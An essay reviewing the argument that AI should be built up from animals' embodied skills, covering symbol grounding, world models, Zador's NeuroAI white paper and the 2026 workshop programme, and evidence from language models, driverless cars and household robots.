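# Building embodied AI grounded in the physical world as animals are: the call to action and what it demands of foundation models

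## What it means for a machine to be grounded in the physical world

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated, so that its actions change what it senses next. A robot arm in a kitchen and a simulated fly walking over simulated ground are both embodied, but a program that only receives and returns text is not. This distinction is central to a 2022 white paper in which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues in neuroscience and AI urged their field to build machine intelligence up from the skills that all animals share.

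Someone at a table says to a robot, "Pass me the cup, but be careful, it is fragile." Most people could do this while talking about something else. The robot has to work out which object the speaker means, reach it without knocking over the kettle, and bring it to a hand that may be moving. It also has to grip the cup firmly enough that it does not slip and gently enough that it does not crack, though the request does not specify how much force to use.

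### The closed loop and the foundation model

When a robot arm reaches for a cup, its camera image shifts and the arm begins to hide the handle. At contact, the fingertip sensors register pressure. These signals result from what the robot has just done and bear on what it should do next, which researchers call a closed loop. *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* (Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, 2006) gives the example of a fish whose movements stir up currents that then push on the fish. The paper distinguishes a trivial meaning of embodiment, that intelligence requires a body, from the more interesting claim that an agent's physical makeup shapes the information its controller receives.

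Much of today's AI learned passively, from data that others collected. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a large language model learns from text. The model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding words to estimate a probability for every possible next word. Training compares that estimate with the word that followed and adjusts the model to make that word more probable in that context. After hundreds of billions of words, the vector for "cup" lies close to the vector for "mug" because the two words appear in similar sentences. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, whereas an active learner gets its data from the results of its own actions.

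### How words attach to things

Grounding is the link between a system's internal states or words and the things in the world they are about. A language model can explain at length why thin porcelain should be held gently, but this leaves open whether its word "cup" is linked to actual cups.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the question its standard form. Harnad imagined a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry would define unknown symbols with other unknown symbols, so the learner could never connect a word to an actual object, such as a cup. Harnad argued that a computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that the symbols' meaning comes from the people who read them.

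Harnad proposes grounding names in the senses. The learner forms an internal copy of the pattern an object produces on its sense organs, keeps only the features that reliably distinguish, say, cups from bowls, and attaches a name to the result. Names grounded this way can then be combined to define new ones. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. Similarly, a robot that had handled things that break could learn from the definition "breaks easily" what "fragile" means, without having to break the cup.

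The claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. In a footnote, Harnad called symbol grounding a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. Engineers have no reason to insist on intrinsic meaning if ungrounded symbols give them all the performance they want, though Harnad did expect grounding to be useful in robotics and machine vision. Harnad also left out motor skills, assuming that the account of the senses would carry over to movement, but movement is most of the difficulty with the cup.

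Roboticists therefore use the word in a more practical way. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates semantic, spatial and physical grounding. Semantic grounding identifies the object that the words refer to. A model may detect every cup and every colour in a scene and still pick the wrong object for "the red cup", and "the cup I used earlier" also requires a memory of past events. Spatial grounding determines where the cup stands and which way its handle points. Physical grounding covers mass, stiffness, contact and slip, and how an action would affect them. A photograph may suggest that a cup is porcelain, but if the cup is opaque, the robot has to start lifting it to tell how full it is. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) likewise counts touch and muscle memory, as well as sight, among the experiences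 that can give words their meaning. The word "fragile", for example, is useful to the person asking only if it changes how the robot grips the object.

### Policy, world model and inverse dynamics model

Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at moment $t$, including the positions of the arm and cup, the tea inside the cup, and the forces between the fingers and the porcelain. Let $a_t$ be the robot's action, such as turning its wrist a little while slightly tightening its fingers. The robot receives only observations $o_t$, such as camera images and pressure readings, which leave much of the state hidden.

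A *policy* is the function that turns what an agent has sensed into its next action. In symbols it is

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, g),$$

a probability for each possible action, given everything sensed so far and the instruction $g$. For the cup, the policy takes in the images, the pressure readings and the spoken request, and outputs something like "two centimetres to the left, fingers slightly tighter". It does this again and again until the cup is in the speaker's hand. A policy can do this well without any explicit prediction of what will happen.

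Prediction is the job of a *world model*, written

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. If an agent is considering squeezing a cup, for example, the model would compute how likely the cup is to stay put, slide or crack.

A robot with a world model can compare actions before it tries any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick firm grip delivers the cup 97 times in 100 and breaks it the other three, while a slow light grip delivers it 90 times in 100 and otherwise fails to lift it. If a delivery counts as 1, a failed lift as 0 and a breakage as a loss of $B$, the firm grip is worth $0.97 - 0.03B$ and the light one $0.90$, so the firm grip is better only while $B$ is below about 2.3. In the speaker's sentence, "It is fragile" describes the state and should raise the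 predicted chance of a crack, while "Be careful" concerns the goal and raises $B$.

An *inverse dynamics model* works out which action leads from one state to the next:

$$p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

An inverse model would assign a high probability to an upward lift if the cup is on the table at one moment and just above it at the next, with fingers round the handle. This is useful because a video of somebody handling a cup shows a sequence of states but no motor commands, and the model can estimate the missing actions.

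Bayes' rule ties the three functions together:

$$p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) = \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{a} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\,\pi(a \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of whoever made the recording, simplified to depend only on the state. If two actions lead to the same next state, their world-model terms are equal, and the formula can distinguish them only by how often the person in the recording chose each one. For example, grips of three and six newtons may hold a cup equally still and so look alike on video, though perhaps only one is safe for the cup.

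### Moravec's paradox

Early AI researchers had expected reasoning to be the hard part, so they were surprised that passing a cup needed so much machinery. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known statement of this observation in 1988. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

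Early AI programs were better at formal reasoning than at handling physical objects. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recounts that by 1965 programs proved theorems in logic and geometry and solved calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, but even the best of these systems needed hours to find a few blocks and lift them off a tabletop, if they succeeded at all. Twenty years later, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

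Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and poorly optimised, so machines could match it sooner. The old skills seem easy to us only because they run without conscious effort. Moravec estimated from the retina's circuitry that matching one human retina would take a billion computations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the day, and that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand times as much. The observation is well documented for its period, but the evolutionary explanation is a disputed conjecture.

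### Building intelligence from the body up

If perception and movement are the hard part, it is reasonable to start with them, as Rodney Brooks did at MIT in the 1980s. A typical robot of the time built a complete symbolic description of its surroundings, planned with it, and then moved. Brooks dropped the central description and gave the robot a stack of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The simplest came first, and later layers could affect earlier ones only by suppressing or inhibiting them. He summed up the programme as "No cognition. Just sensing and action." Brooks denied that he was rejecting every inner model, though people often read him that way. In a passage that *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes, he accepted representations that were partial models of the world, but objected to traditional representation schemes and to explicit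 goals inside the machine.

The approach produced robots that worked in real rooms, but their makers had to design the behaviours around particular machines and tasks. Such a system would have had no way to take in a request for a fragile cup. Others questioned whether robots were needed at all. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks that operating systems and databases are also real environments in which an agent can act and observe the results, and that experiments there take far less effort. His point about acting and observing is fair, but software environments don't help a robot grip objects.

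Other researchers simulated animals in software. *Agar*, Michael Travers's 1988 master's thesis at MIT, described a construction kit that let novices assemble artificial animals from sensors, muscles and computing elements and place them in a shared simulated world. Such creatures came to be called "animats", a term that covers both simulated animals and autonomous robots. The proceedings of the second "From Animals to Animats" conference include Ralph Hartley's 1993 paper on how a simulated *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists study closely, propels and steers itself. By the late 1990s some animal scientists were recommending animats as a way to save time and use fewer living animals.

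Rolf Pfeifer's laboratory in Zurich asked how much of the work the body could do by itself. In an extreme case, a machine with no motors, sensors or processor walks down a slope using only gravity and the pendulum swing of its legs. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) compares powered walkers based on this design with conventional robots, using the standard measure of the motors' mechanical work divided by weight times distance. A two-legged walker from Cornell University scored 0.055, close to the 0.05 estimated for humans. The estimate for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which planned and enforced the path of every joint, was 1.6, about thirty times as much. However, Asimo could also climb stairs, while the unpowered walker could only walk down slopes of certain angles.

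The same laboratory's work on grasping is relevant to the cup. Pfeifer and colleagues describe a robotic hand with elastic tendons, soft fingertips and soft material between the fingers. On a single command, "close", the fingers come together and give way wherever they meet resistance, so the hand fits itself to an object whose shape the controller never computed. Pfeifer's group called this morphological computation, meaning that the body's shape and materials do work the controller would otherwise have to do. They admitted that nobody had managed to measure how much computation a body does. The hand also cannot choose which object to grasp, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer expressly did not extend their claims to planning, abstract reasoning or language.

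### Fluency without touch

Moravec wrote in 1991 that AI programs showed no common sense, and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He expected robots to gain a simulator of their surroundings, in effect a world model, in the 2020s, and engineers to combine it with reasoning programs in the 2030s. Language models instead learned from text alone. By 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could answer commonsense questions, explain jokes and write simple programs.

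Harnad's 1990 paper already contained a reply to systems trained only on text. A footnote holds that for someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, the entire body of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still maintains that ChatGPT does not understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but he admits surprise at how well it does without it. He suspects that part of its success comes from regularities in language itself that come into play at ChatGPT's scale. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn meaning from linguistic form alone. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, it follows that a model with only text to learn from cannot grasp meaning.

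Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They argue that reference depends on whether a system's internal states stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world, and that training on human feedback can put a text-only model in such relations. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. They limit their claim to grounding and do not say that the models understand anything.

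A model could refer to cups perfectly well and still produce no usable grip force. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop held in April 2022, opens with the question of whether networks that learn passively from large data sets can become robustly competent without exploring, handling things and watching what happens, as children do. The question concerns competence more than meaning. The same year, Zador and colleagues proposed that AI go back to the skills such networks had skipped.

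## The call to action and the argument behind it

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) made that proposal as a request for funding in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They posted the white paper as a preprint in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Nature Communications* published it in March 2023. NeuroAI is research that uses findings about brains to build AI, and AI models to explain brains. Zador, who runs a neuroscience laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, had 26 co-authors from neuroscience and AI. They included Doris Tsao and Anne Churchland, who record brain activity in animals; Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning; and Matthew Botvinick and Timothy Lillicrap, who worked at Google DeepMind.

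### What the authors want built

They ask first for people trained in both neuroscience and AI. They expect the hard part will be deciding which details of the brain's circuitry and chemistry matter to AI and which an engineer can ignore. Few researchers can judge this, because neuroscience has mostly trained its students to improve health or to understand the brain for its own sake. The authors suspect this separation between the fields explains why several decades passed between David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual system, around 1960, and the wide use of convolutional networks, the image-recognition networks their findings inspired.

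They also want a shared computing platform for artificial animals. Training one network to control one simulated body could take days on specialised hardware in 2022, and they want many groups to train many such agents over many generations. They compare the platform to a particle accelerator or a large telescope. Its users would work towards the embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of its living counterpart.

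The paper's remaining request is for basic research on how neurons compute. It argues that neuroscientists now know a good deal about single cells and simple circuits, and should turn to how a hundred billion neurons of perhaps a thousand types work together as one intelligent system. American agencies were not set up to fund this. The National Science Foundation funded institutes in which separate groups pursued separate questions, and most other AI grants were side programmes at agencies with other missions, including the Environmental Protection Agency. The paper suggests giving an existing body, or a new agency, the explicit task of supporting NeuroAI.

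### The 2026 programme

In August 2025 the NSF gathered about seventy researchers and programme managers in Arlington, Virginia, to work out what the field should do next. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), published in January, is the full workshop report and includes personal statements from many of the participants. In May, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) condensed the report into a shorter programme with 31 authors, drafted with some help from Claude, Anthropic's language model.

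The shorter paper names three gaps in current AI. The systems cannot interact with the physical world. They stop learning once they are in use, which makes them brittle when conditions change. They also need far more energy and data than a brain does. The paper attributes all three gaps to the models' architecture and considers larger versions of the same models unlikely to close them.

The call to action focuses mostly on the physical gap. A robot has to control its movements continuously, using noisy and partial readings, and it cannot start again after a mistake. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to the usual practice of having one team design a robot's body and another its controller, whereas brains evolved together with the bodies they control. It attributes the rest to passive learning. A child has spent months picking things up before hearing the word "heavy", but a language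 model learns the word from the text around it. The paper suggests training machines in the order in which infants seem to learn, first by watching, then by predicting the results of their own movements, and then by experimenting.

| Gap | Within 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Realistic simulated bodies; robots that keep adjusting to loads and terrain; force and heat sensors that trigger withdrawal reflexes | World models tested on physical robots; fleets that pool their experience; a standard operating system for robots | Robots that cope with novelty and work alongside people in ordinary surroundings |
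| Learning | Memory systems that work at different speeds; shared tests of continual learning | Learned high-level control over low-level control with safety guarantees; systems that track their own uncertainty | Agents that start with useful built-in structure and accumulate knowledge for years |
| Efficiency | Shared chip designs; smartphone AI chips reused in robots | Chips that stack sensors, memory and processing | A system with the performance of today's large clusters that uses less than a kilowatt |

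Digital twins of whole nervous systems, built from wiring maps, are meant to serve all three lines of work. The paper projects a coarse twin of a mouse brain within five years and a human one in twenty. It warns that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic and twenty-year ones conservative. The five-year projections are therefore the ones to check, but they include nothing as definite as a task that a robot will perform by 2031.

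### What has been paid for since

Some of the money has gone to training. In May 2023 the NSF awarded $20 million for ARNI, an institute of artificial and natural intelligence led by Columbia University (Columbia Engineering, *Team Led by Columbia University Wins $20M NSF Grant*, 2023). Every ARNI project has one lead researcher who specialises in natural intelligence and another who specialises in AI (Columbia Engineering, *Engineering x Intelligence*). Zador leads a scheme, funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, that brings AI experts into neuroscience laboratories (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, *NeuroAI program connects AI experts with neuroscientists*).

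The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has shown interest without committing much. Zador helped plan its 2024 workshop on NeuroAI, and *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024* (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2024) lists the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Kavli Foundation among the sponsors. In February 2026 NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) invited applications on several NeuroAI subjects, including how brain and body together produce "embodied intelligence". The invitation is not a separate funding call, so applicants have to compete through NIH's general channels.

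The accelerator-sized platform is missing from this list. In 2026 Zador and colleagues were still asking for common standards for robots, shared data repositories, and access to the clusters of AI chips that companies retire. For comparison, they note that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in one type of system. The field's weaknesses, according to Fellous and colleagues, include having too few visible success stories and the fact that most AI researchers do not care about neuroscience.

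In the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Middlebrooks (2024) asked Zador whether the white paper had met much resistance. Zador replied that nobody bothers to oppose it. He guessed that fewer than one in a hundred people at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were interested in what neuroscience might contribute, and said that the field's share of the money was too small to fight over. So the lack of published rebuttals is poor evidence that the argument is sound.

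### From evolution to engineering

The case for starting with animals moves from natural history to a forecast. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and the resulting circuits already contain the basic ingredients of intelligence: adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.
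3. The time evolution needed for a skill is a rough guide to the work engineers will need to reproduce it.
4. Building machines that match animals in perception and movement is therefore most of the work, and the remaining step to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller.

Zador and colleagues take the claim about abstract thought from Hans Moravec, who also used evolution to explain why machines find perception so hard. They never state the assumption about evolutionary time, but without it the dates have no bearing on engineering. They also argue that the approach is practical because the animals neuroscientists know best, such as rats, mice and monkeys, can guide most of the work. They think a system that faithfully reproduces one species might adapt quite easily to others, perhaps even to humans.

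The dates are accurate enough for the argument. Terrence Sejnowski, who co-wrote both papers, estimates that human language is around 100,000 years old, and Zador said in his interview that it might be as much as a million. Even a million years is only 0.2 per cent of the 500 million that the white paper gives for animal evolution.

The assumption that evolutionary time reflects difficulty is much weaker. For most animals, abstract thought may not have been worth the energy, in which case its absence for 499 million years has little to do with its difficulty. The record can also support the opposite forecast. Octopuses, crows and cats all became very good at perceiving and moving, but none developed algebra. Anyone who argues that the last step is small for anything with animal skills has to explain why only one lineage took it.

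### World models first, words second

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) more fully defend the claim that thought rests on older skills in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, published in July. The request for the fragile cup is their example. They argue that animals build world models by acting, and that in humans language came later and attached to existing models. A child has dropped things before learning the word "fragile". Robot developers often work in the opposite order. They begin with a model pretrained largely on language, add images, and train it to output movements, so what the system knows about cups depends on what people have written about them.

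The best evidence they offer comes from the brain's navigation system. When a rat walks around a box, place cells in its hippocampus fire at particular spots, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a tone that changed in pitch, and had to let go when it reached a target. Some of the same cells fired at particular pitches, much as they fire at particular places in a box. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then made inferences about them. Brain scans of the entorhinal cortex showed a sixfold pattern like the one grid cells would produce if the participants were moving across a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other.

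This is good evidence that brains reuse movement circuits to handle more abstract material, but weaker evidence that thinking has to work that way. Evolution can only modify what an animal already has, so we would expect to find old circuits under new abilities whether or not the abilities needed them. To tell whether they did, we would want to see a thinker without that evolutionary history.

### Reasoning without a body

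Such thinkers now exist. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026). That problem is about shape, and the model solved it without ever having handled a physical object, by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

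*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models lack a separate part that chooses actions and passes them to the part that makes predictions. Its example is a model shopping for ripe avocados, which can write that an avocado is soft but has never pressed one. As part of its evidence that such models reason poorly, the paper cites weak results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The avocado example still holds, but after this result the paper can no longer infer poor reasoning from the lack of actions.

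The same model scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% with a test setup adapted to it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to act to discover the rules. A model that learned mostly from other people's data can therefore also learn from the results of its own actions, at least in a world of coloured squares, where nothing slips or breaks.

Zador told Middlebrooks that, until the week he first used ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without grounding, and had argued about it with people at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models. He then looked for questions that needed physical knowledge, such as what would go wrong with shoelaces made of uncooked spaghetti. Early versions had trouble with these, but GPT-4 explained the shoelace problem at length. He concluded that language is in some sense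 a closed system, in which other words can supply a reasonable answer to almost any string of words.

One can still argue that thought depends on the senses, because language models learn from text by people with hands and eyes. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that this text records many regularities of the physical and social world. On this view, the models borrow their grounding from the people who wrote the text. That may well be right, but it gives up the forecast that engineers would have to rebuild what half a billion years of evolution supplied before they got abstract reasoning. If a machine can borrow its grounding, that step is unnecessary, and in practice engineers got abstract reasoning without it.

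In the full workshop report, Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for general intelligence. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that a body may be the way to the "actual" kind. This is hard to test because for some tasks, such as proving a theorem, a simulated result is also a real one, and the report does not name a mental task at which the simulated kind must fail.

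Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, draws a more useful distinction in the same report. He thinks "artificial general intelligence" has come to cover two targets. One is a system that does most economically valuable work, which he compares to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. The other is a human-like agent that learns all the time, has some kind of body and pursues its own goals. He does not expect language models to become the second kind. The white paper's argument makes more sense as a route to this second target, but the paper presents it as the route to "the bulk of the work in developing general AI".

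The evidence of 2026 does support Moravec's original observation. Abstract thought proved easier to build into machines than evolutionary timetables had implied, and the unfinished part is what animals do well. Matching animals may be most of the *remaining* work, which is a good reason to study them, though the white paper gives a different one.

### Driverless cars

How much work remains depends on what machines can already do in the physical world. In 2023 Zador and colleagues doubted driverless cars, writing that a car would not recognize a crate falling from a lorry as dangerous unless its training had included crates falling from lorries. They added that it might swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag regardless of the danger. They considered this inability to handle unfamiliar situations a serious obstacle to relying on AI. The 2026 paper states more bluntly that AI "cannot interact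 with the physical world".

Waymo's cars interact with the physical world on more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis reported in Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). Nobody can have shown the cars every kind of object that falls into a road over that distance. The figure doesn't measure what a car understands about a crate, but a system that failed badly whenever something new happened would be very unlikely to achieve it.

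Waymo's failures are also instructive. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day", November 2026).

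The hard part of handling a closed freeway is knowing what people mean by it, not seeing it. A human driver who has never met a line of patrol cars crawling across every lane can guess that the officers want everyone to stay behind them, because the driver knows what police officers are for. This case fits the white paper's complaint about novelty rather well, but it fits the proposed remedy less well, since an animal such as a squirrel would not understand the patrol cars either. The car lacked knowledge of human conventions, and Pezzulo and colleagues, who stress learning from social interaction, address that problem more directly than an argument from skills that all animals share.

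Zador had foreseen the public reaction. In 2024 he told Middlebrooks that a self-driving car might come to make fewer mistakes than people do and still disappoint, if it made mistakes that no person would, such as running down a child whom anyone would have seen. California acted over something much milder, with nobody hurt. Zador argued that engineers who want humanlike errors need a system that works as much as possible the way people do. The public reaction doesn't make this remedy necessary, because Waymo could also fix the closures one by one, and a regulator might accept strange errors once they become rare enough.

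Sejnowski proposes self-driving cars as a first test bed for embodiment because they already have limited autonomy. But driving is also an easier form of physical interaction in one respect, because a driver's main task is to avoid contact. The person who wants the cup needs a machine that can handle objects well.

### Factories and kitchens

Zador and colleagues write that the best robot in most homes is a vacuum cleaner that keeps running into the furniture. They add that no robot can cook an omelette in a kitchen it has never seen, starting from whole eggs and separating the yolks. They also write that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a table and wash the dishes.

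Factories had moved beyond this before the workshop met. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot in its warehouses. Most of those machines move shelves, carts and parcels along routes that Amazon designed for them. The humanoid robots that Figure placed at BMW's plant in South Carolina are a closer comparison with an animal's skills. In November 2025 Figure reported that over eleven months its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The robots did one job, in one place, with parts of known shape. Figure also found that the forearm, which packs many moving joints and cables into a small space, broke down more than any other component.

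Homes are harder for robots because no engineer has arranged them. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and offered to have a remote employee steer it through chores it had not yet learned. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot that month, a person controlled all of its movements, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. By then, other laboratories had shown robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had not seen in training. Those robots worked without remote control but often made mistakes. All these figures are a year old and probably understate what robots can do now.

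With the same motors, joints and cameras, the robot could load a dishwasher when a person controlled it remotely, so a good part of what was missing was in the controller. But the operator was very slow, even though the same person could presumably have loaded the dishwasher by hand in seconds. This slowness supports the workshop's point about designing body and controller together, because the operator's brain had developed with a different body, one with sensitive fingertips.

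The evidence suggests that machines do well when the task is fixed or when they need to avoid contact, but become slow and unreliable when they have to handle unfamiliar things in places nobody has prepared. The white paper's claim that AI cannot interact with the physical world was therefore false when it was published. It still has a case, though, because a dog manages unprepared places every day.

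### Birds and aeroplanes

Even engineers who accept that case may doubt that they need to study animals to solve the problem. Zador and colleagues sum up the usual complaint as "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes." Aircraft fly faster and further than any bird, and they do so without feathers.

They reply first that pioneers of flight, including Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers, did study birds, and that some engineers still do. This is true but does not settle much, because a field can outgrow the inspiration its founders needed. Their second reply is that aircraft designers are not trying to match birds, whereas AI researchers say openly that they want to match or exceed humans. In his interview, Zador described AI's idea of success as building "the most birdlike bird we can". If the aim were a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch,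 its designers would do well to study birds closely.

People define success in AI differently. Kanan's ship's computer only has to do the work and need not resemble a person. Zador wants a robot that washes the dishes, does not step on him, and does something sensible if the house catches fire. A dishwasher cleans plates without imitating a person at a sink, much as an aeroplane flies without imitating a bird, but it cannot clear the table or respond to a fire. The aeroplane analogy therefore holds for any single job that engineers can define in advance, but Zador has the stronger case for a machine that has to live among people and deal with whatever comes up.

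Blake Richards, who co-wrote both papers, uses the same comparison for a more modest purpose. In the workshop report, he observes that birds and aeroplanes both must deal with lift and friction, and that brains and AI systems likewise share certain problems, such as working out which of many internal connections deserves the credit for a success. These shared problems give the two fields a reason to read each other's work, but not to copy each other's solutions.

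### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers challenges a stronger version of the claim that thinking rests on sensing. He argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses. Such a being could do mathematics, follow a logical proof, and reflect on its own existence, since none of these subjects has to be seen or touched. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses is not enough to show that it does not think or understand. Chalmers does not claim that current models do think, and he allows that senses may greatly extend what a thinker can do.

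Participants in the workshop reply with words whose meaning does seem to depend on a body. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, asks in the workshop report how a language model could grasp the meaning of "grasp" when it has never grasped anything. Rao makes the same point about "soft" with the avocado example. But a thinker with a hazy idea of softness would be like a person blind from birth with a hazy idea of scarlet, who misses something real but can still think. The theorem-proving systems of 2026 also look more like Chalmers's pure thinker than anything that existed when he described it, though imperfectly, because they learned from what embodied people wrote and, in many cases, from pictures.

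Chalmers's argument doesn't undermine most of the programme, because it concerns whether a mind without senses is possible. A robot handling the fragile cup has a different problem, and could fail at it even if it understood everything that can be put into words about porcelain.

### The bitter lesson

Engineers more often cite Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and found that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, until a general method that could use more computing power overtook it. In chess, large-scale search beat programs full of human chess knowledge, and similar shifts followed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton considered the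 contents of minds hopelessly complicated, so he advised researchers to stop building in what they think they know about them and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. On this view, a research programme that copies the brain's layout would help at first but lose its value within a few years.

Zador and colleagues reply that the ideas being scaled have never come from scaling itself. Neural networks, convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, each gave AI abilities that no larger version of its predecessor had. They say most of these ideas drew on neuroscience, including the transformer, whose attention mechanism they trace to how the cortex selects what to process.

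Zador's own view of transformers complicates the argument. Eighteen months earlier, he had told Middlebrooks that transformers were almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI. He saw very little in them that he expected to find in a brain, and he attributed their success to how well they suit the chips they run on. The history therefore supports the need for new ideas better than it supports neuroscience as their source, at least for the most important architecture of the past decade.

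Pezzulo and colleagues note that text is compact, plentiful and easy to process on existing hardware, while the experience of a moving body is continuous, bulky and expensive to collect. If methods succeed partly because they suit the available machines, the success of general methods in language does not prove that the same methods will be best for embodied AI, and may only show that computing power was easiest to apply to language.

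Sutton, who wrote the standard objection to the white paper's forecast, "The Bitter Lesson", also disagrees with the paper less than engineers who quote the essay tend to suppose. The essay's argument counts against wiring a diagram of the mouse cortex into a model, but not against learning from one's own actions, as in reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from experience, and said that somebody who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The white paper makes the same forecast in nearly the same words.

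### Which parts of an animal matter

Pezzulo and colleagues support the programme, but they make the most damaging admission about it. After describing five brain systems that current AI mostly lacks, they concede that nobody yet knows with confidence which features of the way animals learn about the world are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They add that the passive approach may never hit a hard limit, and that passive and active learners might arrive at similar representations of some subjects, such as space. Biology also does not give engineers a method precise enough to follow. They have one for building vision-language-action models, although those models need a lot of data.

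They answer that the biological route, unlike the other, never requires attaching meaning to words afterwards, because every step starts from something an animal can already do. They think this may matter most for robots that live with people, since human care for others seems to grow out of bodily feelings and early attachment, which may be difficult to add to a finished machine. They present this as a reason for hope, and offer no experiment in which a robot with such foundations does better than one without.

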